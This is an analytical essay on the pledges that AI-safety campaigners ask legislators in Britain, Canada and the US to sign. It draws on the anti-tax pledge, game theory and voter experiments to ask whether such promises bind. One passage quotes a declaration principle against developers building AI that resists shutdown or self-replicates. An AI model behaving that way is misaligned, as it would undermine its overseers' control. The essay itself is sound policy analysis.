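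Superintelligence is also harder to define than an income tax rate. ControlAI's Canadian statement defines superintelligent AI by the harm it could do. Applying this definition before such a system exists means predicting what it will be able to do, and the company building it is likely to predict less harm. The ControlAI co-founder who testified in Canada defined superintelligence by its capabilities instead. The British statement doesn't define it, so two signatories could disagree about which systems a bill against superintelligence should cover without either contradicting what they signed.

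Campaigners could write pledges that name particular features of an AI system. One principle of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is that developers must not design AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Engineers can test for some of these abilities, and lawyers could turn the list into clauses of a bill. But the principle is about how developers design AI, so a legislator who endorses it has not promised to do anything.

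Promises to "support policies" leave the choice of policy to the signer. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The halt would continue until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A legislator's promise to vote for that bill would be checkable, but a signer of the AI Pact could vote either way without breaking the pledge, because the pact contains no moratorium.

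The Canadian statement poses an added difficulty because its aim depends on other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. Such a treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Canadian signatories could therefore do everything in their power without getting a treaty, and any who did nothing could blame Washington and Beijing.

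They could still put the first step to a recorded vote. Canada's larger opposition parties can choose the subject of debate on certain days, so the Bloc could move that the government begin the negotiations the statement demands, though the motion would not bind ministers. Two of the signatories from the governing Liberal Party, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, are former cabinet ministers. If the government opposed the motion, they would have to choose between supporting the demand they signed and voting with their party.

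### The case for soft wording

Vague wording is often deliberate. Lobo-Lewis told WIRED that the AI Pact is meant as a "floor", a minimum that many candidates can accept. The organisers were thinking especially of candidates with strong ties to labour, since several unions support data centres for the construction jobs. Alexander McCoy, a progressive strategist who works on AI, made a similar point about swing seats, where candidates are focusing on jobs and the cost of living, and some do not want to rule out a data centre that might help with either.

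The argument is reasonable, and a candidate who signs a modest text remains free to go further. Osborn told WIRED that data centres can bring jobs and infrastructure, but also that "calling a time-out right now doesn't seem like a horrible thing". A pact that included a moratorium might have lost Osborn, the only non-Democrat to sign at its launch. But the soft wording had not attracted any Republicans by then, although Lobo-Lewis said they would be welcome. The wording may have broadened the pact's appeal more among Democrats than across the parties.

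People who will sign only a soft text are often those least willing to take a risk for the cause, so softening a pledge to add them can lengthen a campaign's list but weaken its position in a vote. As an invented example, suppose that 100 legislators sign a soft text and each becomes one percentage point more likely to vote for a ban, while 20 sign a firm text and each becomes ten points more likely. The soft text produces one extra vote on average and the firm text produces two.

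Comparing ControlAI's two statements gives a rough idea of how many signers a stronger demand puts off. In Canada, ControlAI had briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. If the 15 named signatories besides Champoux are close to the full number outside the Bloc, then between one in eight and one in six of the legislators briefed from outside that party had signed. In Britain, where the statement asks for regulation, about half of the legislators briefed had gone on to sign by May 2026. The stronger Canadian demand may explain the difference, but so may the countries' politics and the fact that one person ran the Canadian campaign. The British letter supporting Sobel's bill is evidence against the first explanation, because support at Westminster held up fairly well when the request became an outright ban.

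The tax pledge also shows that a firmly worded pledge can attract many signers. Americans for Tax Reform counts 238 members of Congress among its signers and describes signing as about as routine for a Republican as filing the paperwork to run. Most of them belong to a party that already opposed higher taxes, and the group campaigns against signers who break their word. No party has yet made superintelligence its issue, so a campaign that copied the tax pledge's wording today would be asking most legislators to take a position before their leaders do.

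A campaign can keep its softly worded pledge and add a firmer one for those willing to go further. British signatories could promise, for instance, to vote for Sobel's bill at second reading (the first vote on a bill's general principles) and against any amendment that removes its ban on development. An outsider could check both promises against the voting record. Fewer MPs would sign, and some would have good reason to refuse, since a bill can change a great deal before its final vote. The promises would also remain untested unless the bill reached a vote.

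## When breaking a pledge costs votes

If Sobel's bill reached a second reading and an MP who had promised to vote for it voted against it, campaigners could prove that the MP had broken a promise. The proof would matter only if somebody punished the MP, which in a democracy ought to be the voters' job. Political scientists use the term audience cost for the support that a politician loses by saying one thing in public and then doing another. They have measured it mostly in experiments, and its size depends heavily on the issue, the politician's excuse and the voter's party.

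### Why a promise can be worthless

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the basic theory of cheap talk in 1982. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and can say anything about it without penalty. The receiver can trust the message only as far as the two want the same thing. If their interests partly overlap, the receiver can believe only a rough message.

A backbencher who privately worries about superintelligence but also wants to become a minister shares only some of the campaigners' interests. Campaigners can probably believe this backbencher who says the subject is serious, but they have much less reason to believe a promise to defy the whip.

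Aragonès, Palfrey and Postlewaite (2006), in *Political Reputations and Campaign Promises*, model candidates who care only about policy. If there is only one election, the winner does what they like best, because voters have no later chance to punish them. Voters know this and ignore all promises. If a particular promise did win votes, every candidate would make it regardless of what they meant to do, and voters would learn nothing from it.

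### How future elections make promises believable

Promises start to matter when candidates expect to stand again. In the repeated version of the model, two candidates compete in a series of elections over a policy on a line from −1 to 1. The median voter, in the middle of the electorate, is at 0. One candidate's preferred policy is always to the left of 0 and the other's is always to the right, but both shift between elections as new issues come up. Each candidate promises a policy, the voters choose a candidate, and the winner decides whether to keep the promise. Voters believe promises that a candidate would find worth keeping, but they never believe a candidate again after one broken promise.

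The winner therefore weighs a gain now against a loss later. The gain from breaking a promise is the distance between the promised policy and the winner's favourite. The loss is that the candidate can no longer win over the median voter by promising to move towards the centre. How much this matters to the candidate depends on δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that combines the candidate's patience with the chance of standing again. Aragonès and colleagues calculate the furthest that a candidate can credibly promise to move from their favourite policy:

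- If δ is ½ or less, the distance is 0, so voters believe nothing.
- If δ is between ½ and ¾, the distance is 1.5 × (1 − √((4 − 5δ) / 3δ)).
- If δ is ¾ or more, the distance is 1, which is enough to bring even the most extreme candidate to the median voter's position.

Suppose a politician cares about the next election nine-tenths as much as this one. If the politician is certain to stand again, δ is 0.9 and voters can believe any promise to move to the centre. If the chance of standing again is two in three, δ is 0.6 and the politician can credibly promise to move only 0.38. If the chance is one in two, δ is 0.45 and voters should not believe any promise to move.

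This is awkward for ControlAI because about half of its Westminster signatories are peers, whom voters cannot punish. The model implies that if peers promised to vote for a ban, the promise would not change how they voted, and the same is true of an MP who plans to retire. Peers may still keep their word out of honour, or because they care what colleagues think of them, but the model does not include those motives.

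According to Aragonès and colleagues, promises should also be less credible where many parties compete, because each candidate has a smaller chance of winning later elections and so less reason to protect a reputation. On this point, American campaigners have an advantage over British ones, since fewer major parties compete in American elections.

Even with δ close to 1, the model has another stable outcome in which candidates make promises at random and voters ignore them. Promises work only if voters expect them to work. When voters do expect this, a promise gives many of them a shared standard for judging a politician, which they would otherwise struggle to agree on. A short, clear pledge does this better than a long declaration with 33 principles.

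If a candidate detests a policy enough, concern for their reputation will not make them keep a promise to support it, because breaking the promise is worth more to them than everything they would lose later. Voters can see this in advance. A pledge may therefore keep a lukewarm supporter of a ban from switching sides, but it will not make a determined opponent reliably vote for one.

### The decision to keep or break

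Voters in the model see every breach, which real voters do not. Adding the chance of detection gives a simple condition. Signers who would prefer to break a pledge will keep it when:

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from breaking it

Suppose an MP thinks that obeying the whip is worth as much as 3 percentage points of the vote at the next election, because it protects the MP's career and brings help from the party. Suppose also that voters who learned of a broken pledge would cost the MP 10 points. The MP will then keep the pledge only if the chance of being caught is above 30%. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 1 point and the MP will obey the whip. (An MP who wants to vote for the ban anyway has nothing to gain by breaking the pledge, and will keep it whatever the chance.)

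A politician is caught breaking a pledge only if someone notices the vote, voters hear about it, and they accept that it broke the promise. If each step has an even chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all three is one in eight. The wording of the tax pledge makes it easy to show that a vote broke it, while the wording of ControlAI's British statement makes this very hard.

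A field experiment in the Philippines shows how much the middle step can matter. For *Making Policies Matter*, Cruz, Keefer and colleagues collected promises from candidates in consecutive mayoral elections and shared them with randomly chosen voters. Voters who received both the current and the past promises rewarded incumbents who had kept their word. It is encouraging that promises mattered at all in places where vote buying is common, but the researchers had to deliver the information themselves.

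### What a signature reveals

The same condition affects who signs. Imagine 100 legislators, 30 of whom are sincere, meaning that they would vote for a ban even against the whip. If 80% of the sincere legislators and 20% of the other 70 sign a pledge, it has 24 sincere signers and 14 insincere ones. The probability that a given signer is sincere is then 24 out of 38, or about 63%.

Suppose instead that breaking the pledge is less risky, and 60% of the insincere legislators sign. They add 42 names, the list grows to 66, and the probability that a signer is sincere falls to 36%, only slightly above the 30% that campaigners would have guessed for any legislator before anyone signed. If the insincere signed at the same rate as the sincere, the list would reach 80 names and campaigners would learn nothing from it about who is sincere.

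About 48.5% of the British legislators ControlAI briefed signed, but that rate doesn't show how many signers were sincere. If 30% of the briefed legislators were sincere and 80% of the sincere ones signed, about half the signers were sincere. If only 10% were sincere and the same share of them signed, about one in six signers were sincere. To learn which is closer to the truth, campaigners would need to see how signers behave when their support could hurt them.

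A heavier penalty for breaking a pledge should make the list of signatories shorter and more informative, because insincere legislators who expect to break the pledge will not sign. Parties seem to understand that a promise is more convincing when breaking it would hurt them. *Why all these promises?* (Vestergaard, 2025) analysed 330,850 statements from party manifestos in 11 countries and found that parties made a higher share of firm commitments on issues they had begun to give more attention. Vestergaard's explanation is that they were making up for past neglect. Most parties have said little about superintelligence, so by this logic a party that wanted credibility with voters on the subject would have reason to make a firm promise.

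Because of the selection effect, even an informative list of signers may not change how any politician votes. A pledge gains legislative votes only from insincere signers who find, when the vote comes, that breaking it would hurt them too much.

### The tax pledge in the laboratory

The most striking evidence that voters can punish politicians for breaking a pledge comes from the American political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling, who studied the anti-tax pledge. Earlier researchers had argued that interest groups get commitments by choosing politicians who already share their views and by dealing with the same politicians repeatedly. Tomz and Van Houweling argued that a pledge also works through voters, who will punish a politician for breaking it even if they disagree with what was promised.

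The experiments took place in 2011, during a standoff over the federal debt. Ratings agencies were threatening to downgrade the government's credit, which gave signers about as good an excuse for raising taxes as they were likely to get. Respondents chose between anonymous senators, one of whom had signed the pledge and then broken it. The tax increases in the scenarios came with spending cuts and went towards reducing the deficit.

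WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012) reported that in a contest between a Republican who had signed a pledge not to raise taxes and a Democrat who had not, breaking the pledge would hurt the Republican unless 98% of voters wanted higher taxes. Even respondents who wanted both spending cuts and tax increases called a senator who agreed with them but broke the pledge "dishonest" and "immoral".

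The 98% figure implies that breaking the pledge gained the senator almost no support even among voters who wanted higher taxes. For gains and losses to balance when 98% of voters want higher taxes, the average gain among those voters must be about one forty-ninth of the average loss among the rest. Voters who wanted higher taxes liked the senator's new policy, but they disliked the broken promise almost as much.

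Real senators behaved as if they believed something similar. In April 2012, the Senate voted on the Buffett Rule, a minimum tax of 30% on millionaires. WBUR reported that 73% of Americans favoured it, far short of 98%, and that 41 of the 47 Republican senators had signed the pledge. The only Republican to vote for the rule was Susan Collins, who had not signed. The vote is consistent with the experiments but is weak evidence, because senators who refuse to sign an anti-tax pledge are probably less opposed to taxes already.

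The journalist Ezra Klein objected that voters in the experiments knew nothing about the senators except the pledge. He thought that a senator with a strong personal connection to constituents, such as Tom Coburn of Oklahoma, might survive breaking a pledge when a weaker incumbent would not. Joshua Tucker, a political scientist who quoted Klein's objection in Washington Monthly, agreed that the loss of votes probably varies between politicians, and pointed out that an experiment with a "Senator A" and a "Senator B" cannot measure by how much.

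Klein also wondered whether legislators could protect each other by all breaking the pledge at once. Tucker doubted that Republicans would ever get that far. Each would face the threat of a challenger in the next primary, so even those who favoured a deal on taxes would prefer it to pass without their vote. For British MPs, the party whip solves this coordination problem. If a government ordered its MPs to vote against a ban on superintelligence, dozens of signers could break their pledge on the same evening, and each could say that the party had made the decision.

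### Excuses and new information

The idea of audience costs comes from the study of international crises, where researchers have tested excuses more directly. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014 and told them all that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the US president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and in others the president said the United States would stay out. The president then either followed through or did the opposite. Some respondents whose president changed course also read that new information had come in and that military experts agreed with the change.

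| What the president said | What the president did | Reason for changing course | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | – | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | None given | 29% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | – | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | None given | 41% |
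| Would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

Without an excuse, a president who failed to carry out a threat had an approval rating 22 points lower than one who had promised to stay out and did. (Tomz had found a gap of 16 points in an earlier experiment with a similar design.) Sending troops after promising to stay out reduced approval by 12 points. When the excuse was new information, breaking the promise to stay out reduced approval by almost nothing, and a president who abandoned a threat was 14 points more popular than one who had never made it.

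Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had tested the same excuse in 2012. In their experiment, as Levy and colleagues report it, 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, compared with 33% for one who stayed out from the start. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result suggests that the excuse removes the penalty but not that it earns a reward. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and the backing of military experts separately, and each reduced the penalty.

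These results suggest that it may be hard to hold politicians to a promise about a fast-moving technology. They also seem to contradict the tax experiments, in which a senator who broke the pledge lost support even in a fiscal emergency. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the tax pledge makes no exception for emergencies. The subject probably matters too, since most voters have an opinion about taxes but have to take somebody's word about military intelligence.

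Outside an experiment, the politician's opponents can also respond. An experiment on Donald Trump's reversals did not test how Congress or the news media would react, according to an account in Good Authority, which adds that members of both parties had criticised Trump for backing down from a threat against Iran. Respondents to Levy and colleagues' survey read that the experts agreed with the president, and they read nothing that contradicted this.

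A politician's explanation for changing position can be effective without new facts. Joshua Robison ran two large experiments on American adults who learned that a politician had changed position. According to Poli Sci Data's summary of the argument, a politician can limit the damage by persuading voters that the new position is right or that the change was a matter of principle. A pledge signer who votes against a ban could try both arguments.

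Experiments give campaigners mixed evidence on whether to word a pledge as a promise to do something, such as vote for a ban, or as a promise not to do something. In the crisis experiments, voters punished the president less for breaking a promise to stay out than for failing to carry out a threat, and when the experiment was repeated in 2021 they didn't punish the broken promise at all, according to *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). But the tax pledge is also a promise not to do something, and voters enforced it strongly in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiments.

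Levy and colleagues offer a better explanation. The president specified exactly what would trigger the threat but attached no conditions to the promise to stay out, so respondents may have taken the promise to mean "at this time". If that is right, a pledge should specify when it applies, whether the signer is promising to vote yes or no.

### Voters go easy on their own side

Many voters judge a broken promise by the party of the politician who broke it. *When Is a Pledge a Pledge?*, which covers three experiments with about 6,000 respondents in the United States, Britain and Denmark, found voters unwilling to hold their own party to account. Political Science Now's *How Partisanship Twists Accountability* describes a related experiment by Tabitha Bonilla, in which respondents were told about an imaginary official who kept, partly kept or broke a promise on immigration. Respondents were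 more willing to reward officials from their own party for kept promises and to forgive them for partly kept ones. For example, Democrats gave credit to a Democrat who had promised to block money for a border wall and tried but did not fully succeed.

Partial credit of this kind would help signers of AI pledges a great deal, because they can nearly always point to something they did. An MP who votes against a ban can mention a speech about superintelligence or a letter to a minister, and supporters of the MP's party may feel that this fulfils most of the promise.

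Foreign crises may be an exception. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that Republicans as well as Democrats punished Trump for making a threat and backing down, although a justification reduced the penalty. Partisan voters may punish their own side more readily when a leader has embarrassed the whole country than when the dispute is over how much of a domestic promise was kept.

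All the candidates in an American primary belong to the same party, so party loyalty gives voters no reason to excuse the one who broke a pledge. A broken pledge should therefore hurt more in a primary than in a general election, which fits Tucker's point about challengers. Nearly all the early signers of the AI Pact were Democrats, and many held or were seeking seats where a rival from their own party could use a broken pledge against them. British voters have no equivalent to the primary, since party members and officials choose the candidates, and most people vote for a party rather than a candidate.

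Voters also differ in how much they care about politicians keeping promises for its own sake. In *Do Election Pledges Matter?*, Bytzek, Dupont and colleagues (2025) surveyed 841 people twice and told some of them about pledges the government had kept or broken. Broken pledges reduced trust in government only among some groups, such as people who considered it important that politicians keep their pledges.

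Markwat's *Pledge-based accountability* concludes that most voters think promise-keeping is important, but care even more that decisions match their own preferences. This is hard to reconcile with Tomz and Van Houweling's finding that even supporters of a tax increase condemned a senator who broke a pledge by raising taxes. The tax experiments showed respondents a famous signed pledge and gave them little else to consider, while Markwat's conclusion draws on research about the ordinary promises that governments make at elections. A pledge on AI is much closer to an ordinary promise, in that few voters have heard of any of the texts that legislators have signed.

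### What happens to governments that break their word

In experiments, researchers tell people about a broken promise and record how they respond. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* (Matthieß 2020) examined whether voters act on broken promises in real elections, comparing the records of governing parties in 14 countries with their results at the next election. Parties that had kept more of their promises did better. The share of promises kept ranged from under a quarter to over 90%.

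The effect was no stronger where voters could easily tell which party was responsible, such as under a single-party government, although Matthieß had expected it to be. Earlier studies of real elections, each limited to particular countries or regions and a single economic promise, had found no electoral punishment. The difference suggests that voters respond more to a government's general record than to any one broken promise. Nobody can randomly assign governments to keep or break their promises, so some parties that kept more of them may have done well because they were more competent or luckier in other ways.

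The finding is most relevant to Labour's manifesto promise of binding AI regulation, which ControlAI, in its British statement, asks the government to keep. If Labour breaks that promise, Matthieß's results suggest this will count against it at the next election, but only as one item in a long record. The lost votes would also hurt the whole party, including Labour MPs who had spent years asking ministers to act.

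*Asymmetric Accountability* (Naurin, Soroka and Markwat, 2019) reports two online experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, that asked about promises a government had really made. One took place at the start of the government's term and the other in the middle. Broken promises often affected people's opinion of the government more than kept ones did. Keeping a promise could even reduce the government's overall support, because people who had never supported it moved further against it than its supporters moved in its favour.

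Voters seem to treat individual legislators in a similar way. ELTE's *New Publication Asymmetric Accountability* (2026) describes an experiment by Zsófia Papp in which representative samples of voters in France, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland compared imaginary legislators with different records. Voters consistently punished legislators who did less than their peers, and more strongly than they rewarded those who did more. The experiment covered how well legislators respond to voters in general, including on policy and help for constituents, rather than signed pledges. But if voters judge legislators against their colleagues, a signer who breaks a pledge alongside 50 others should be punished less than one who breaks it alone.

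A legislator who keeps an AI pledge may win few votes for it and may attract well-funded opponents, as Alex Bores did after cosponsoring the RAISE Act, while one who breaks it may lose votes. A cautious politician who understood this would avoid signing any pledge that others could check, which may help explain why texts with softer commitments have gathered signatures so much more easily.

### Would voters punish a broken AI pledge?

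None of these experiments involved a promise about AI, so any estimate of the votes a politician would lose by breaking one has to start with how much AI matters to voters. ControlAI's polling shows wide support for safety rules, but people can agree with a policy and still vote on something else. The strategist Alexander McCoy has said that candidates in American swing seats are focusing on jobs and the cost of living. Candidates have a strong incentive to judge correctly what decides votes, so their focus suggests that many people do vote on other issues.

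The number of messages people send to their representatives roughly indicates how many feel strongly about an issue. ControlAI's supporters had sent about 15 messages per British constituency by May 2026, and about 450 per American congressional district by August. A typical British constituency has over 70,000 voters, and an American district has several times as many. The people who write are probably the ones most likely to change their vote over a broken pledge, but there are not yet enough of them to worry a representative in a safe seat.

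Suppose an MP breaks a promise to vote for a ban that most constituents support, and one voter in five learns of it from campaigners' leaflets and advertisements. If one in twenty of those voters changes their vote because of it, the MP loses 1% of the total vote. An MP with a majority of a few hundred should worry about that, but most MPs would worry more about the whip. In the tax experiments, by contrast, everyone who judged the senator knew about the broken pledge.

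Breaking a pledge could quickly start to lose legislators more votes if AI became a leading election issue, or if an accident made people feel personally threatened. Opponents could then search the public record for pledges that looked harmless when legislators signed them. This possibility gives a list of signatures some value even while the issue is minor, but it also gives careful legislators a reason not to sign.

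Politicians who broke a pledge could claim that the facts had changed more easily on AI than on almost any other subject. A signer who had promised to support a ban could say that researchers had found a reliable way to control advanced systems, or that another country was about to build superintelligence first and a national ban had become dangerous. Most voters could not check either claim, and both companies and campaigners could supply respected scientists to argue about it. In the crisis experiments, excuses based on secret military intelligence worked, and claims about AI would be much more like those than like claims about an income tax rate.

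Sometimes the excuse would be true. Aragonès and colleagues expect that even politicians who value their reputations will break some promises when nobody knows at election time what choices will come up later. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that pledges can produce unrepresentative policies by stopping politicians from responding when public opinion changes. WBUR raised a similar objection, citing the sociologist Max Weber's "ethic of responsibility", under which politicians should judge themselves by results and break their word if the country's interest requires it. Supporters of a ban could reply that a legislator who changes course on superintelligence may not get a chance to correct the mistake. But they also think the technology is changing very fast, so they can hardly insist that the facts of 2026 will settle every later vote.

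Campaigners could deal with both honest and dishonest excuses by writing the exceptions into the pledge. A pledge to vote for a ban could borrow the Future of Life Institute's two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and public support, and name who would decide whether that consensus existed. A signer could then change course without breaking the pledge if both conditions were met, but not on the strength of a reassuring report from a single company.

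Exceptions of this kind would also make a breach easier to explain to voters, who would not need to follow the technical argument to see that the signer had agreed to wait for a particular finding and had not waited. The campaigns would probably still have to tell them, because few other people are likely to be watching how an MP votes on superintelligence.

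## How organisations enforce pledges: the anti-tax pledge and AI election spending

Americans for Tax Reform has tracked legislators' votes on taxes for forty years. It is a fairly small organisation, with an income of about $6.5 million in 2024. It can't discipline anyone, but it can ask every candidate to sign its pledge, publish the answers, tell signers which votes would break the pledge, and make trouble for those who cast them anyway. No AI campaign does all of this yet.

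### How the tax pledge works

Anti-tax pledges predate Americans for Tax Reform and go back to the 1972 race for governor of New Hampshire, according to the group's *Common Questions Asked About the Taxpayer Protection Pledge*. The group has sent its pledge to every candidate for federal office since 1986, and it offers a version to candidates in all fifty states.

Because every candidate is asked to sign the pledge, anyone who doesn't has visibly declined. Ted Yoho, a Republican who ran for a House seat in Florida in 2012, had to explain his refusal. He said that the pledge "puts a handcuff on you" and would be ridiculous if the country had to pay for a world war, according to PBS NewsHour's *Norquist Anti-Tax Pledge Plays Starring Role in Fiscal Debate* (2012). Yoho won, so a candidate could refuse and still be elected, at least if he campaigned against tax increases in other ways.

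Americans for Tax Reform's online database has a page for non-signers as well as signers, and visitors can ask for an email when their representatives sign. The group also publicises names shortly before elections. Before Pennsylvania's primary in May 2026, it listed a senator, seven House members and a House candidate who had signed, and pointed out that no Democrat in Congress had.

Some signers reject the group's view that the pledge binds them for as long as they hold the office. Robert Andrews, a New Jersey Democrat, signed in 1992 and was still on the list twenty years later, although his chief of staff said the pledge had covered only one term. Political Wire's *Lawmakers Publicly Disavow Tax Pledge* (2011) reported that several other members on the list said they had specifically refused to sign during their latest campaigns. A campaign that collects AI pledges could avoid such disputes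 by printing an end date on the form and asking politicians to sign again at each election.

Signers also need to know what counts as a breach. The rules for the state pledge allow no exceptions. Even in a natural disaster, legislators are supposed to cut other spending instead of raising taxes. A charge counts as a fee rather than a tax only if it pays for a specific service, only the users pay it, and they could buy the service privately. A tax cut that offsets a tax increase has to take effect over a similar period.

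Grover Norquist, the group's founder, tells legislators how these rules apply before they vote, so they cannot later claim they didn't know. In 2011, as states struggled with large deficits, he warned Republican legislators off some deals and approved others in states including Georgia, Arizona and California (Williams, 2011, *Anti-tax pledge directs budget debates nationwide*).

Americans for Tax Reform maintains that voters, rather than the group, enforce the pledge, and Norquist often says that signers made their promise to constituents. Gale and Kelly (2004), in *The “No New Taxes” Pledge*, put "enforced" in quotation marks but named the group as the enforcer, and wrote that it had "shown no remorse" in attacking supporters of tax increases, most recently in Alabama. Both descriptions are partly right. Voters decide how many votes a politician loses for breaking the pledge, but the group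 makes them much more likely to hear about it. Its allies also hear about breaches through the weekly meeting it hosts for conservative activists and Republican leaders.

### The number of signers

| Date | House signers | Senate signers | Total in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | 216 | 42 | 258 |
| 2011–12 | 238 | 41 | 279 |
| January 2013, by the group's own count | 219 | 39 | 258 |
| July 2026 | 194 | 44 | 238 |

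The number of signers in Congress mostly follows the number of seats Republicans hold. About 91% of Republicans in Congress had signed in 2004 and 88% in May 2026. The number will probably fall again in January 2027, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the 2026 midterms.

Some politicians listed as signers do not consider themselves bound by the pledge. The group counted 219 signers in the incoming House of 2013, but no more than 212 of them considered themselves bound, according to MPR News' *Some GOP lawmakers now flout anti-tax man Norquist* (2012). At the same time, the number of House Republicans who had declined to sign rose from six to 16.

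In 2011–12 the signers were a majority of the House and could have stopped any increase in income tax rates by themselves. Gale and Kelly noted that even the 2004 signers, slightly less than half of each chamber, could have upheld a president's veto of any tax increase, since overriding one takes two-thirds. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want to pass a law, which a third of a legislature cannot do. In the United States, however, a third could uphold a veto of any bill that stopped states from regulating AI, if signers promised to oppose such bills and a sympathetic president was ready to veto them.

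### Tests in Washington

George H. W. Bush is the usual cautionary example for Republicans who consider raising taxes. He promised "no new taxes" in the 1988 campaign, accepted a budget deal that raised them in 1990, and lost the 1992 election. Gale and Kelly compared this story with Gallup's polls. Bush's approval rating fell around the time of the deal, although the public may have been reacting partly to the admission that the deficit was a serious problem. It then rose to about 90% in March 1991, around the first Gulf War, and fell steadily to 35% by July 1992. Because the largest fall began months after the deal, it is less likely that the tax increase caused his defeat.

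Approval ratings can't rule out some lasting harm among committed Republicans. But the pledge deters politicians if they believe that breaking it loses elections, and Gale and Kelly gave the persistence of this belief as one reason to take the pledge seriously. AI campaigners have no comparable story about a politician who broke a promise on AI and lost.

During the debt crisis of 2011, activists from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, asked members of Congress to sign a different pledge, called Cut, Cap and Balance. Signers promised to oppose raising the limit on federal borrowing without deep spending cuts, a cap on spending and a balanced-budget amendment. Congress ended the crisis by passing the Budget Control Act, a compromise that fell short of these demands.

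*Tea and Sympathy* (2014) examined who had signed and how they voted. Very conservative members who signed early opposed the compromise, while a number of less conservative members who signed later broke their pledge by voting for it. The paper attributes the signatures to both grassroots pressure and members' own sympathies, and concludes that movements work well with true believers but have difficulty winning over fence-sitters. This should worry ControlAI, whose list grew faster once MPs saw trusted colleagues on it. If Westminster resembles Congress, the first ten or so signatories are the most likely to keep their pledge, and ControlAI should be more cautious about relying on later ones.

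The tax pledge faced its hardest test at the end of 2012, when tax cuts passed under George W. Bush were about to expire as part of the "fiscal cliff". Republicans had begun to distance themselves from Norquist. Senator Bob Corker, newly re-elected, said "I'm not obligated on the pledge", and John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, had called Norquist "some random person".

In December, Boehner proposed "Plan B", which would keep the tax cuts for everyone except people earning over $1 million. Norquist's group ruled that voting for it would not break the pledge. Norquist argued in The Washington Times (2012) that rates were going up anyway, so letting some of them rise was not a tax increase. Slate's *Grover Blinks, the Club for Growth Rages* (2012) reported that the Club for Growth, a conservative group that backs challengers in Republican primaries, was furious.

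Whether the final deal broke the pledge depended on timing. The top income tax rate rose automatically from 35% to 39.6% at the start of 2013. Later on 1 January, Congress voted to restore the lower rates for most people but not for the highest earners. Americans for Tax Reform (2013) therefore described the bill as a tax cut of $3.7 trillion over ten years. Members who voted for it had kept the pledge, as had those who voted against it, because the pledge does not oblige anyone to support a tax cut. Norquist had told CNN that the deal was "technically" not a violation, according to Mediaite's *Voting For Fiscal Cliff Compromise ‘Technically Not A Violation Of The Pledge’*.

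The ruling is defensible, because House Republicans had voted in July 2012 to extend all the lower rates, and no signer voted on 1 January 2013 to raise a rate above its level that morning. But the ruling is more lenient than Gale and Kelly's 2004 reading of the pledge, in which signers seemed to be promising to oppose the expiry of any temporary tax cut unless an equal cut replaced it.

Norquist also had a practical reason for leniency. House Republicans voted 151 to 85 against the deal, according to The Washington Times (2013), with Boehner in favour and the next two leaders, Eric Cantor and Kevin McCarthy, opposed. Only six House Republicans had declined the pledge, so at least 79 of the 85 who supported the deal had signed it. If Norquist had ruled that they broke the pledge, his group would have had to campaign against at least 79 of its own signers, including the Speaker, or publicly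 fail to enforce it.

Norquist's ruling did not fully protect the Republicans who had voted for the deal, because other conservatives could still punish them. Within days, the Washington Examiner reported, they were trying to head off primary challenges from angry conservatives and defending the vote as one that preserved tax cuts for most Americans.

Recent federal tax laws have been easier for signers of the anti-tax pledge. The largest, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, cut taxes by several trillion dollars over ten years, according to Brookings' *The only tax pledge worth making* (2025).

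### The Arkansas tax votes of 2019

State legislators have had more trouble keeping the pledge. In Arkansas, 15 of the 100 representatives and eight of the 35 senators had signed it by 2019. That year Conduit for Action, a local anti-tax group, tracked seven bills that it considered tax increases. According to Conduit News' *The “No Tax Pledge”* (2019), 21 of the 23 signers voted for at least two of the bills, and some voted for six.

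The state pledge is worded to cover every tax, but legislators still had excuses. Some argued that putting a sales tax to a referendum was different from voting for it, though they had promised to oppose "any and all efforts" to increase taxes. Two of the measures used the word "fees" for charges on phone and water bills, but by Conduit's reading these charges did not meet Norquist's narrow definition of a fee.

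The count comes from campaigners who opposed all seven bills, and legislators might classify some of the bills differently. Still, it seems unlikely that 21 signers could all have kept the pledge as written. The two signers who voted for none of the bills were both representatives, and made up 13% of the signers in that chamber. Four representatives who had not signed, about 5% of the non-signers there, also voted for none. The numbers are too small to show whether signing had any effect.

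Voters had little chance to punish the signers. Conduit complained that many legislators who had voted for the taxes had no opponent at the next election, and that most Republican incumbents who had an opponent faced someone further to the left. It advised readers to nag their legislators instead. The pledge relies on the threat of a more conservative challenger in a Republican primary. Where none is likely to stand, a strict text and a published list of votes may achieve very little. An AI campaign would have the same problem in any safe seat where it could not find a rival candidate who cared about AI.

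### Signers' votes and non-signers' votes

Gale and Kelly compared the votes of signers in Congress with those of other members. On the 2003 tax cut, 99% of signers who voted were in favour, compared with 11% of the others. Party, rather than the pledge, explains most of this gap, since all but five of the 258 signers were Republicans and about nine in ten non-signers were Democrats. On the 2002 tax cut, which had support in both parties, nearly all the signers and 96% of the others voted yes.

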